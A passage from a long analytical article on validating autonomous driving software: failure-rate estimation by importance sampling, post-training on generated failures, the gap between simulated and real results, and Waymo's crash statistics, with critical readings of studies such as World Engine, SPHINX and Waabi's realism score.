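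Even a varied list of likely failures does not give a failure rate. Suppose the most likely failing run has a probability of 1 in 100 million, and a thousand others each have a probability of 1 in a billion. Fixing the most likely failure would remove about 1 percent of the risk.

### Getting a rate from biased tests

Importance sampling recovers the rate. The tester draws scenes from a test distribution q, in which dangerous scenes are common, and then corrects for the natural distribution p. For each scene x, the failure indicator I(x) is 1 if the software fails and 0 if it does not. After n runs, the estimated rate of failure in natural traffic is

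estimate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If a scene is a thousand times as common in the test as on the road, a failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Searching for failures can take far fewer runs than random sampling. With random sampling, the relative error (the typical error divided by the true failure rate) is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures, so an error of 10 percent takes about 100 failures. At one failure per million runs, that means 100 million runs, or about 32 years of simulated driving if each run lasts ten seconds.

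If the software fails one time in ten under the test distribution, and every failure has the same weight p/q, that weight must be one in 100,000, because a tenth of it is the true rate of one in a million. The relative error is √(0.9/(0.1n)), or √(9/n), which falls to 10 percent at n = 900. Those 900 runs take two and a half hours of simulated driving and should produce about 90 failures.

The tester needs the fewest runs when all the failures have equal weights. If the weights typically differ from their average by three times that average, the tester needs 9,900 runs instead of 900. That is still far fewer than random sampling needs, but long scenes can remove the advantage. A 30-second scene with ten decisions per second has 300 steps, and its weight is the product of 300 ratios, one per step. If each ratio independently varies by 30 percent around its average, the variation compounds,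 and reaching a 10 percent error takes more than 100 trillion runs, far more than with random sampling. If the test distribution differs from natural driving at only three steps, about 1,200 runs are enough.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature. They started from records of natural driving and trained the vehicles around the tested car to attack it, but only at moments when an attack could matter. During training, they cut the uncritical moments out of each drive and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real automated car on motorway and city test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. They reported that this evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than natural traffic would. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024)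 later applied dense reinforcement learning to test environments that adapt during testing.

### Errors that more runs cannot fix

This kind of speed-up gives the same answer sooner, and that answer is only as good as the natural distribution p. Suppose that, under p, the one-in-a-million failure needs a pedestrian who steps out very late, which happens once in 10,000 encounters, and a van driver who reacts slowly, as one in 100 does. If one van driver in 20 actually reacts slowly, the true failure rate is five in a million, but the test will still return one in a million, with an error bar of 10 percent. Running 9 million scenes instead of 900 shrinks the error bar to 0.1 percent but leaves the estimate at the same wrong value.

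Even if the two frequencies are correct, multiplying them can give the wrong result. If drivers react more slowly at dusk, when pedestrians are also harder to see, slow reactions and poor visibility coincide more often than the product of their frequencies.

Leaving out part of the natural distribution is harder to notice. Suppose half of the failures involve a child who runs out after the first pedestrian, and the test distribution never includes a second person. The estimate then converges to half the true rate. Testers can check their weights by averaging p/q over all runs, failed or not, which should give 1. This check would miss the omission if the missing scenes made up one in two million encounters, because the average would be 0.9999995.

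Including such scenes very rarely is not much better. If the child appears in an average of one in 100,000 runs, there is a 99 percent chance that 900 runs will include no such scene, and the estimate will again be about half the true rate. If the child does appear in those runs, that single failure raises the estimate to more than 50 times the true rate. A learner can easily create this problem, because once it finds a reliable way to cause crashes, it concentrates its runs on it.

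Some newer searches look for believable or surprising failures without estimating how often they would occur in real traffic. Lu and colleagues' crash-based traffic model is one example. To calculate a crash rate from its collisions, a tester would need to know how much more often each one occurs in the model than in real traffic.

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, one language model writes scene layouts and an independent one criticises them. After each simulation, the program either varies a layout that caused trouble or tries something new. Its developers, at the University of York, argue that reinforcement learning needs complicated rewards and millions of rounds of training, and lacks a language model's knowledge of the world. A language model may well come up with a flare that no engineer listed, but nobody can say how likely it was to do so, which leaves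 q in the formula unknown.

### Training on the failures

Developers mostly search for failures to remove them, and many now use post-training to do this. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, defines post-training as a stage that comes after the software has learned an initial way of driving and aims to improve closed-loop behaviour rather than the fit to recorded data. *World Engine* (2026), a paper by university researchers and Huawei engineers, provides the most useful controlled comparison between post-training on found failures and simply adding more driving data.

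The World Engine team used nuPlan, a public collection of driving recordings, and worked in four steps:

1. They trained a driving network on about 50,000 recorded scenes, teaching it to imitate human drivers.
2. They had the network plan a path through those same scenes, while the other traffic followed its recorded paths. They flagged 5,340 scenes in which the plan led to a collision or off the road.
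3. They rebuilt the flagged scenes with Gaussian splatting, the reconstruction method described earlier, and used a learned traffic model to vary what the other road users did. It could, for example, steer a neighbouring car towards cutting in.
4. They let the network practise in these scenes, with rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving smoothly. A penalty for straying far from its original behaviour, and a share of ordinary recordings in the training data, kept it from forgetting how to drive normally.

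The flagged scenes made up about a tenth of the training scenes, so "rare" here mainly means difficult for this fairly small network, and few of the scenes would be rare on the road.

For the test, the team took 288 failure-prone scenes from a separate part of nuPlan and ran each for four simulated seconds. A run counts as a success if the car hits nothing and stays on the road. The table also gives two scores from these closed-loop runs, one for progress and one for overall driving, which combines safety and progress. It includes an open-loop driving score for the difficult scenes as well.

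| Training after the base stage | Success (%) | Progress | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6 | 51.0 | 60.2 | 49.4 |
| Difficult recordings, by imitation | 74.5 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 52.6 |
| Difficult recordings, with rewards | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Synthetic replays of difficult scenes | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 | 62.7 |
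| Practice in difficult scenes, without the traffic model | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 61.9 |
| Practice with the traffic model (full method) | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 | 59.8 |

The full method cut the number of failed scenes from about 76 to 32 out of 288, far more than chance would produce. Further training on ordinary recordings made the success rate slightly worse, so neither luck nor extra training explains the gain. Luck was a possible explanation because when test scenes are picked for their difficulty, some of the original failures are bad luck, and any retrained network can pass those scenes without being better.

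The two rows with difficult recordings show the results of the simplest remedy, which is to pick rare examples out of the logs and train on them. With rewards, this raised the open-loop score by 12 points but did not change the success rate, presumably because the network's own small errors took it off the recorded paths once it was driving. A company that measured only the open-loop score would have reported a large improvement even though the car crashed just as often.

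The success rate can also mislead, because a car that stops and waits for four seconds usually succeeds. Training on synthetic replays succeeded in only about five fewer scenes than the full method, a difference that could easily be chance, but it had by far the lowest progress. The traffic model also seems to have made the car more cautious, since adding it raised success by 11 points and lowered progress by 9. The full method has a modestly higher closed-loop score, which takes both success and progress into account.

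### What the headline figures refer to

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim on the *World Engine* project page to have achieved gains equivalent to 14 times as much training data, but their experiment supports a smaller claim. They trained networks on between 12,000 and 103,000 scenes, and the 50,000-scene network, after post-training, beat one trained on twice as many scenes without it. They got the 14-fold figure by extrapolating a curve to about 700,000 scenes, seven times the largest set they tried. In the paper, they also give a figure of roughly ten times.

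The page also advertises a 45.5 percent lower collision rate for Huawei's driver assistance system, which the team trained on over 80,000 hours of driving before applying the same method. That figure comes from 643 simulated cut-ins. In 1,206 other difficult encounters, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8 percent and collisions at junctions by 24.1 percent. Across 10,986 ordinary scenes, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2 percent, which is reassuring because fixing rare cases could have made everyday driving worse.

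Percentages alone do not show how reliable these gains are. A fall from 11 collisions to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 are both reductions of 45.5 percent, but only the second would be hard to attribute to chance. The Huawei test also compares the network before and after post-training, but does not include a version given the same amount of extra training on only ordinary clips. Post-training used 15,000 processor-hours and five ordinary clips for every generated one, so some of the improvement may come from the ordinary clips.

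The team then drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai. The retrained car needed no intervention, while the original needed one, when it failed to respond to a car merging into its lane. By the rule of three, 200 kilometres without an intervention is compatible with a rate as high as one every 67 kilometres. If the two versions were equally good and drove the same distance, a single intervention would have occurred in the original half the time. The drive showed that the retrained software could control a real car, but it was too short to show that the car had become safer.

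Fleet development depends on repeating this cycle many times, each time finding the improved network's failures and training on them. With the nuPlan network, several rounds tended to make the driving unstable, perhaps because a network with 58 million adjustable values is too small to learn new corrections without disturbing old ones. The team leaves open whether larger networks would avoid this problem, so for now these results support only one round of repair.

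### More ordinary driving

Instead of hunting for failures, developers can collect more driving of every kind and train larger networks on it. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps at Waymo. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, filtered to remove duplicates and keep the data varied. They trained 84 networks of different sizes to predict how road users would move, varying the amount of computation by a factor of more than 100.

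To make the best use of ten times the computing, a developer should make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. With the same amount of computing, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving networks need more data to learn the less common ways people drive.

They also had the networks drive in 30-second simulations of scenes chosen for interest and variety. Some of the other vehicles followed recordings, while others reacted to the car. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Before counting failures, they adjusted the networks to be about equally assertive. This meant a network could not do well simply by hanging back, which was the problem with the World Engine success rate.

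The number of failures fell steadily as computing grew, roughly following a power law, so if ten times the computing halves the failures, halving them again takes another factor of ten. The fitted curve flattens towards a level of failures that more computing would not remove. The prediction error flattened in a similar way, and Baniodeh and colleagues give possible reasons that include limited data and information lost between the sensors and the planner.

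The World Engine team reads too much into this study by citing it to support the claim that millions of uneventful recordings do little for rare moments. Waymo's researchers did not measure rare moments separately, and failures kept falling on their varied test set. They also increased data, network size and computing together, so the result does not show the effect of data alone.

The two experiments also differ greatly in scale. World Engine's largest training set had about 103,000 scenes, while Waymo's had 541 million overlapping examples. Gains that level off at 103,000 scenes might resume with a larger network and much more data. Nobody has yet compared training on found failures with training on ordinary driving at Waymo's scale and on the same test, which would help a company decide how to spend its budget.

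### The objection that a repair may be narrow

Both approaches assume that a better test result means a better driver. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on generated failures can improve performance on a narrow set of generated cases without fixing the underlying weakness. The paper's reason is that a crash does not reveal its cause. One car may hit an oncoming vehicle because it recognised the vehicle late, and another because it recognised the vehicle in time but kept changing its planned steering direction. A search that rewards crashes scores the two equally, so the scenes it collects may not provide the training the software needs. The search may also exploit a quirk of the simulator, or keep finding one type of crash that is easy to produce.

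Their own system, SPHINX, therefore tries to explain a failure before generating new scenes. It examines four things in each video frame:

- which parts of the image influenced the decision
- how much of that influence came from irrelevant parts, such as buildings or sky
- how uncertain the network was about steering, throttle and brake
- how abruptly its commands changed from one frame to the next

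A vision-language model reviews the worst stretches of driving and describes what went wrong. A language model then plans scenes that should expose the same weakness, a simulator runs them, and the developers add the results to the training data.

In one example, a driving network meets a vehicle coming the wrong way. Before retraining, it steers almost straight and applies a little throttle until the last frame shown, when it brakes fully. After retraining, it releases the throttle and brakes at around 40 percent while the vehicle is still approaching.

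Do and colleagues also checked whether the image regions in their explanations affected the steering. Over 13 frames, covering those regions changed the steering noticeably, while covering random patches hardly did. This supports the explanation for that sequence, but 13 frames of one manoeuvre are little evidence about other failures.

In the main comparison, the researchers retrained four driving networks on scenes from SPHINX and from two rival generators, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, and measured how often each network completed a scene without an infraction. The average success rate across the four networks was 30 percent before retraining, 50 percent after training on ChatScene's scenes, 65 percent with LLM-Attacker's and 90 percent with SPHINX's. These large differences held for all five kinds of scene: a car cutting in from the left, sudden braking, a parked vehicle pulling out, a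 collision at a junction and a wrong-way driver.

However, the test scenes came from the same three generators. A network trained on SPHINX scenes was therefore tested partly on scenes from the program that produced its training data, and some may have been identical to its training scenes. This overlap does not explain the whole lead. If each generator supplied a third of the test scenes and the SPHINX networks passed every SPHINX scene, they must still have passed about 85 percent of the others. That would be good evidence that the training carries over from one generator to another.

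The paper is also inconsistent in two places. It describes MILE as one of the four networks, but the results list TCP instead. SPHINX is supposed to reject scenes in which other vehicles drive the wrong way, yet a wrong-way driver is one of the five kinds of scene in the test. The original objection is still only an argument, since Do and colleagues show no network that improved on its generated cases but kept the underlying weakness.

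### New scenes, familiar hazards

To test the objection, researchers would have to train on some types of hazard and test on others. None of these three studies did so:

- World Engine's 288 test scenes came from separate recordings, but they involve junctions, traffic lights, stop signs and other vehicles, as the training scenes do.
- Waymo's team tested on a varied set that was separate from its other validation data, but withheld no type of hazard and reported one total for all failures.
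- SPHINX's test used the same five kinds of scene throughout, in versions from different generators.

The drive in Shanghai tested the network on a new encounter, but with a type of hazard it had practised for. World Engine describes the drive as a genuine test of generalisation because the car that merged could not have appeared in any earlier recording. However, cutting in is one of the manoeuvres that the team's traffic model generates on purpose.

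Do and colleagues did not test whether training on some kinds of scene helps with a kind left out. They could do so with little extra work by training on four of their five kinds and leaving out every wrong-way driver. Before retraining, their networks handled a wrong-way driver 31 percent of the time on average. If training on cut-ins and sudden braking raised that to 80 percent, the networks would have learned something general about vehicles on a collision course. If the rate stayed near 31 percent, developers would have to find and fix each type of failure separately.

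In the world with 100,000 hazards, how much a repair helped depended on how many related hazards it fixed. A developer cannot learn that number by testing on new variants of the training scenes.

Even a good result would apply only to types of hazard that somebody had thought to leave out of training and put into the test. World Engine can find failures only in scenes that a car has recorded, and its developers say it cannot discover a type of situation missing from the logs. They suggest having a program invent scenes from rules or search a learned model for them, but they have not yet tried either.

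## Whether simulated results hold on the road

Nearly all the driving in those experiments was simulated, so the results apply to real traffic only as far as the simulators match it. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the same situation on the road.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which the gap can mislead developers. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real road hides real failures and creates false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that would not happen on the road, and engineers then respond to these false alarms by looking for faults that don't exist. In the near-miss with the pedestrian and the van, an overly alert simulated van driver would create false confidence, while a delay in generating images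 would cause a false alarm.

When a company calls its simulator realistic, it may be answering any of four questions:

| Question | In the near-miss | What a developer can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Do the images look right? | Is the pedestrian sharp or blurred? | Real and simulated images |
| Do the sensors and perception respond alike? | Does the software detect the pedestrian at the same moment? | Detections in real and simulated versions of one scene |
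| Do other road users behave alike? | How soon does the van driver brake? | Recorded and simulated movements |
| Is the verdict the same? | Does the car stop in time in both? | Results of one test in the simulator and on a road or track |

A simulator can match the road on one measure but not on another. In the UniSim experiments, for example, the vehicle detector responded much the same to real and simulated images, but the complete driving system did not. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that 94 percent reported some kind of measurement or validation. But only 61 of the 235 studies reported more than one family of measures, out of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The others cannot show, for example, whether better simulated images lead to more accurate test results.

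*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) shows how to separate errors caused by simulated images from other simulation errors. The simulator's developers took 50 clips of cars following others or cutting in, and ran the same driving software on the road and in simulation. The simulated car could drift from the real path because of errors in the images, the traffic or the vehicle's motion. The developers then reran the simulation, giving the software detections from the real drive instead of simulated images. The drift was nearly the same, so the images were adding little error, at least in these short and ordinary scenes.

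### Waabi's realism score

Waabi announced its 99.7 percent realism score for Waabi World in March 2025. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes the method as paired testing, in which the same software drives the same scenario once on the road and once in simulation:

1. A truck drives on a real road and records the scene.
2. Waabi builds a digital copy of the scene, including the other road users and their movements, the weather, the light and the road surface.
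3. The copy supplies the opening of the simulation. The same software release then drives in closed loop, usually for tens of seconds, while the simulated road users react to it.
4. Waabi measures the distance between the path of the real truck and the path of the simulated one.

The score is then

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

A score of 99.7 means an average relative distance of 0.003.

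Comparing each real drive with its simulated counterpart is a much better check than comparing totals. Urtasun gives the example of a truck that brakes hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but for different reasons. In the simulator it falsely detects pedestrians in crowds, and on the motorway it falsely reacts to pieces of tyre. The totals match, so only a comparison of individual drives reveals that the simulator gets every case wrong.

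It is less clear what the 99.7 percent covers. Waabi chose the scenarios, built the copies, ran the tests and calculated the score itself. Urtasun reports "extensive paired tests" but doesn't say how many there were or how Waabi selected them. Her five examples, all routine motorway manoeuvres, score between 99.0 and 99.8 percent. In them, the truck makes room for a vehicle on the shoulder, takes an exit, lets other vehicles merge, gets past a slow truck and changes lanes for merging traffic.

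She also does not say what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, a truck that covers 600 metres in 20 seconds has an average error of 1.8 metres. That hardly matters if the simulated truck is behind the real one on an empty road, but to the side it is about half a lane.

An average can also hide a few large errors. Suppose a company runs 1,000 paired tests of this length. In 990 ordinary tests, the simulator scores 99.9 percent. In the other ten, a police officer steps into the road and the real truck brakes to a stop, but the simulated truck fails to detect the officer and drives on. If the real truck starts braking four and a half seconds into the test, the two trucks are about 120 metres apart on average, and the simulator scores 80 percent. The average over all 1,000 tests is still 99.7 percent, even though the simulator was wrong in all ten tests with an officer.

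Small errors can matter just as much. In the near-miss, the simulated car stops just under a metre from the pedestrian. If the real car brakes a tenth of a second later, it hits the pedestrian at about 3 metres per second. Over a 20-second test, this pair would score more than 99.9 percent even though only the real car hits the pedestrian. Waabi could address both problems by publishing separate scores for each type of situation and counting the pairs in which only one of the two trucks crashed or braked hard.

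How much this matters depends on what the simulator is for. Urtasun notes that even a basic simulator can catch software bugs. But she also told Tech Brew that simulation would be "a very big part of the evidence" that Waabi's trucks are safer than human drivers. For that purpose, rare situations matter most, and they are the hardest to pair with real drives because a truck has to encounter them on the road first.

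### Repeating simulated tests on a track

Developers can stage some dangerous situations on a closed track. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) staged one in which a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The car, a Lincoln, ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The team built a digital copy of a test site in California and simulated 1,294 versions of the encounter, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. About 2 percent of the runs counted as unsafe, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

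The team then picked seven versions and repeated them on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Versions | Track runs | Same verdict on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5 percent) |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 14 (93.3 percent) |

In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy after Apollo failed to detect it for at least a second. The one unsafe run among the supposedly safe versions was a very near miss. The car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, measured centre to centre, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulation.

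This is a very good result for choosing track tests. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day for about 25 runs, so they could not have tried a thousand versions to find the dangerous ones. The result is much weaker evidence that a version is safe if it passes in simulation. The simulator passed about 1,270 versions and flagged about 26. If five in eight of the flagged versions were unsafe on the track, about 16 would be unsafe. The passed versions would include as many unsafe ones if only one in 80 were unsafe, and 15 track runs cannot rule that out.

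The track results also varied between runs of the same version. In one version, the closest distance was 4.78 metres in the simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres on the track. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The team therefore simulated several track runs using their actual timings. The simulated and real paths still differed at their worst points by 5 to 11 on a measure that combines metres and seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Even identical simulations gave somewhat different results because Apollo's timing varied.

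The study covered only one scenario, and it used old software and a simulator that predates learned simulators. But it is still unusually useful because Fremont and colleagues published the result of every run, including those where the simulator was wrong.

Waabi has since found a way to test more dangerous situations on a track. *The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) describes mixed reality testing, in which a real truck drives on an empty track while an onboard simulator adds virtual road users to its camera and lidar data. The software might detect a virtual child running out from behind a parked car and brake, with nobody in danger. This tests the real brakes, tyres and computer delays, which a pure simulation can get wrong, but not whether the software would detect a real child, because the child's image comes from the simulator. Waabi had used the method for more than two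 years by July 2025, but Urtasun gives no figures for how often its results match those of physical tests.

### Newer comparisons with real vehicles

Researchers have also begun to compare learned simulators with real driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a world model from Xiaomi, a Chinese phone and car maker. The company ran six versions of its driving software in the world model and in real vehicles, and counted incidents such as hazardous lane changes and late braking. The six versions ranked in the same order in both. The correlations were −0.88 for lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, where 1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The minus signs presumably mean that higher simulator scores went with fewer incidents on the road.

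This evidence is more relevant than a comparison of images because it concerns what the cars did. But with only six versions, a correlation of magnitude 0.84 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to almost 1. A simulator can also rank versions correctly and still misestimate their risk. If it showed only a tenth of each version's hazardous lane changes, the ranking would be perfect but the estimated risk would be ten times too low. Xiaomi can reasonably use such a simulator to choose between two versions, but it needs other evidence to decide whether the better one is safe enough.

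Results from two tests may also match well overall but poorly on collisions. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the scores of eight driving systems in NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator. NAVSIM's overall score correlated with Bench2Drive's at 0.90, but its collision score correlated at only 0.45, because nearly all the systems scored close to the maximum on it. Neither benchmark tests systems on the road, but a simulator's collision scores can also correlate weakly with road results when few of the tested systems crash.

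*Cam2Sim* (2026) tested one driving system in the real world, in a standard simulator and in a simulator with images made by Gaussian splatting, with three runs in each. With the Gaussian splatting images, the system's paths were closer to the real ones than in the standard simulator, and its steering was steadier. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

How closely a simulator matches a real car also depends on what is measured. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares the two in manoeuvres such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round and drives on forwards. The shape of the manoeuvre matched well, but the simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real car's, and its peak roll was only about a tenth as large. The real car reached up to 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8 in the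 simulator. On the same curve, that difference could explain a factor of about five in sideways acceleration, but it can't explain the roll, which should have been greater in the faster simulated car. A developer could therefore trust this simulator to predict where the car ends up, but not whether it tips over.

Comparisons in normal traffic are rare for practical reasons. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from recorded junctions, does not include one because no two trips through a real junction involve the same people making the same movements. The paper adds that controlling the traffic artificially could endanger other road users.

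### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

A developer who knows that a simulator is wrong can still use it, provided there are enough real trials to measure the error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of paired trials to correct a large number of simulated ones:

estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

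Suppose a developer stages 100 randomly chosen pedestrian encounters on a track and repeats them in simulation. The car passes 90 on the track and 94 in the simulator, so the simulator overstates the pass rate by 4 percentage points. In 2,000 further simulated encounters, the car passes 96 percent. The corrected estimate is 96 − 4, or 92 percent.

The track tests alone would have given an estimate of 90 percent. The corrected figure is higher because the 100 staged encounters happened to be slightly harder than average, as the car's lower simulated score on them shows. It is also more precise: if the only disagreements are four encounters that the car passed in simulation and failed on the track, the typical error falls from 3 percentage points to 2. Matching that precision with track tests alone would take more than 220 encounters.

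The method depends on the simulator getting individual encounters right. If its passes and failures were unrelated to those on the track, the typical error in this example would rise to almost 4 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the simulator.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, so their results do not show how well it works for driving. They used 60 pairs of real and simulated trials at a time. When the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, adding as many as 700 simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 percent. With another control program and a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20 percent. In a third setting, where the correlation was about zero, the simulations did not help. Even with a good correlation, the benefit levelled off as they added simulations, because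 the 60 pairs limited how precisely they could measure the simulator's error.

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar correction to driving. At NVIDIA, they paired 138 real drives through junctions and 75 around bends with reconstructions of the same drives, and added several hundred simulations of each kind. They measured how close the car came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the middle of its lane. The correlations between real and simulated measurements were above 0.9, and the correction reduced the variance of the estimates by 70 to 83 percent. For the closest distance at junctions, 138 paired drives were as informative as 807 real drives without simulation.

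These large savings came under favourable conditions. The same software drove in simulation and on the road, and the simulator reconstructed scenes that the car had already driven through, which is where reconstructions work best. Badithela and colleagues also warn that Luo's method can overstate its precision when there are few pairs. In their tests, the method's error margins contained the true average less often as they added simulations.

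Luo and colleagues acknowledge a bigger limitation, that they estimate averages and may miss rare dangers. Every drive has a closest distance, so 138 drives give 138 measurements of it, but probably no serious crash. Suppose a simulator predicts one crash in a million encounters, and 300 paired encounters show no disagreement. By the rule of three, crashes that the simulator misses could still occur in up to one encounter in 100. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million real encounters, which is the road testing that the simulator was meant to replace.

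Developers can get around this only by assuming how ordinary measurements relate to crashes. For instance, they might use the closest distances measured to estimate how often a car will hit someone. The earlier estimate of injuries from false braking used the same kind of reasoning, and this one is just as sensitive to the assumed probabilities. Luo and colleagues also assume that the paired drives are a random sample of normal traffic, but companies tend to collect interesting drives.

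### Cummings's and Koopman's objections

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the American road safety regulator, thinks companies test their world models far too little. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, she calls using simulated data both to build and to validate them "the ultimate in hubris" and predicts that it will lead to deaths. Koopman says that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every random hazard, and he questions where the ground truth is when one AI system generates the world in which another learns to drive.

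One danger is that a world model and the driving software trained in it share a mistake, as Waymo's Driver and Critic could. If the world model has learned that pedestrians always step back when a car fails to slow, the software may learn not to slow, and it will then pass every test in that simulated world.

Waymo replied to Axios by citing its safety record, in which its driverless cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Because Waymo relies heavily on simulation in development, this record is good evidence against the prediction that cars developed this way must be dangerous. But it reflects everything Waymo does, including years of road testing and remote help, so it does not measure the simulator's accuracy. It also covers software and streets Waymo has already used, while the company needs its simulator most for new software and new cities. Waymo adds that its world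 model reached the highest realism to date in internal benchmarks, but outsiders cannot check this without the benchmarks.

In reply, Waabi cited its 99.7 percent score. Every paired test behind that score includes a real drive, which answers Koopman's question about ground truth. Cummings's charge of validating simulated data with simulated data therefore does not apply to these tests. But the critics' objection still holds for generated crashes that no truck has experienced, because Waabi has no real drive to compare them with. The score also does not show that Waabi has tested enough, as Cummings demands, because Waabi has not published how many pairs it used.

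Neither company addressed Koopman's point about hazards that nobody anticipates, which even a perfectly realistic simulator would leave unsolved.

### What regulators require

Urtasun told Axios that companies should have to prove their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. The UN rules of June 2026 partly address this. They require virtual test tools to meet "strict credibility criteria", according to UN News. The rules consist of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185, which sets uniform conditions for approving vehicles with automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

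Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that manufacturers must show that their track tests, road tests and simulation toolchains (the sets of programs that together produce a simulated test) are credible. The results then form part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment from June 2026 that would require manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. For Waabi World, this could mean stating whether the 99.7 percent figure covers emergency braking, snow or people directing traffic.

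The draft global regulation leaves much of the judgement to assessors. It relies on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This suits simulators, because an error that is acceptable on an empty motorway could be fatal beside a pedestrian. But two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same simulator. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes a companion document with explanations and examples, including for simulation credibility, which should help reduce such differences.

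Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month later. The European Union supports the rules, and its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, have required a credibility assessment of simulation tools since 2022.

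The United Kingdom and the European Commission have since proposed using Regulation 185 as a basis for letting virtual tests replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants at a workshop on the idea had not yet settled how many levels of credibility to define, how to handle uncertainty and safety margins, or what qualifications authorities would need to judge a manufacturer's simulator.

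## What crash rates of deployed fleets show

Crash records from real traffic do not depend on the accuracy of a simulator. In the United States, companies must report crashes of their automated vehicles to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Researchers divide the number of crashes by the miles driven to get a crash rate. To compare that rate with human driving, they must choose which crashes to count and which human drivers to use as the benchmark, and both choices can greatly change the result.

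### Waymo's record to June 2026

The latest data on Waymo's safety page cover 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For each type of outcome, Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The ranges reflect chance variation in Waymo's counts but not uncertainty in the human rate.

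| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's vehicles had three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but even the unfavourable end of the range is a large reduction. The count could still rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it and lists cases without a report as unknown. If the count rose to eight, the reduction would be 86 percent.

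The human rates come from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also assumes that 32 percent go unreported. This national estimate may be wrong for a particular city, but the reduction would still be about 74 percent without this adjustment.

The percentage reductions also depend on how often human drivers crash in each city. Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56), yet the reduction was 90 percent in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix, because the human rate in San Francisco is more than three times as high. Waymo's reported 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta means little because human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same 8.6 million miles.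 They would have none about one time in seven by chance.

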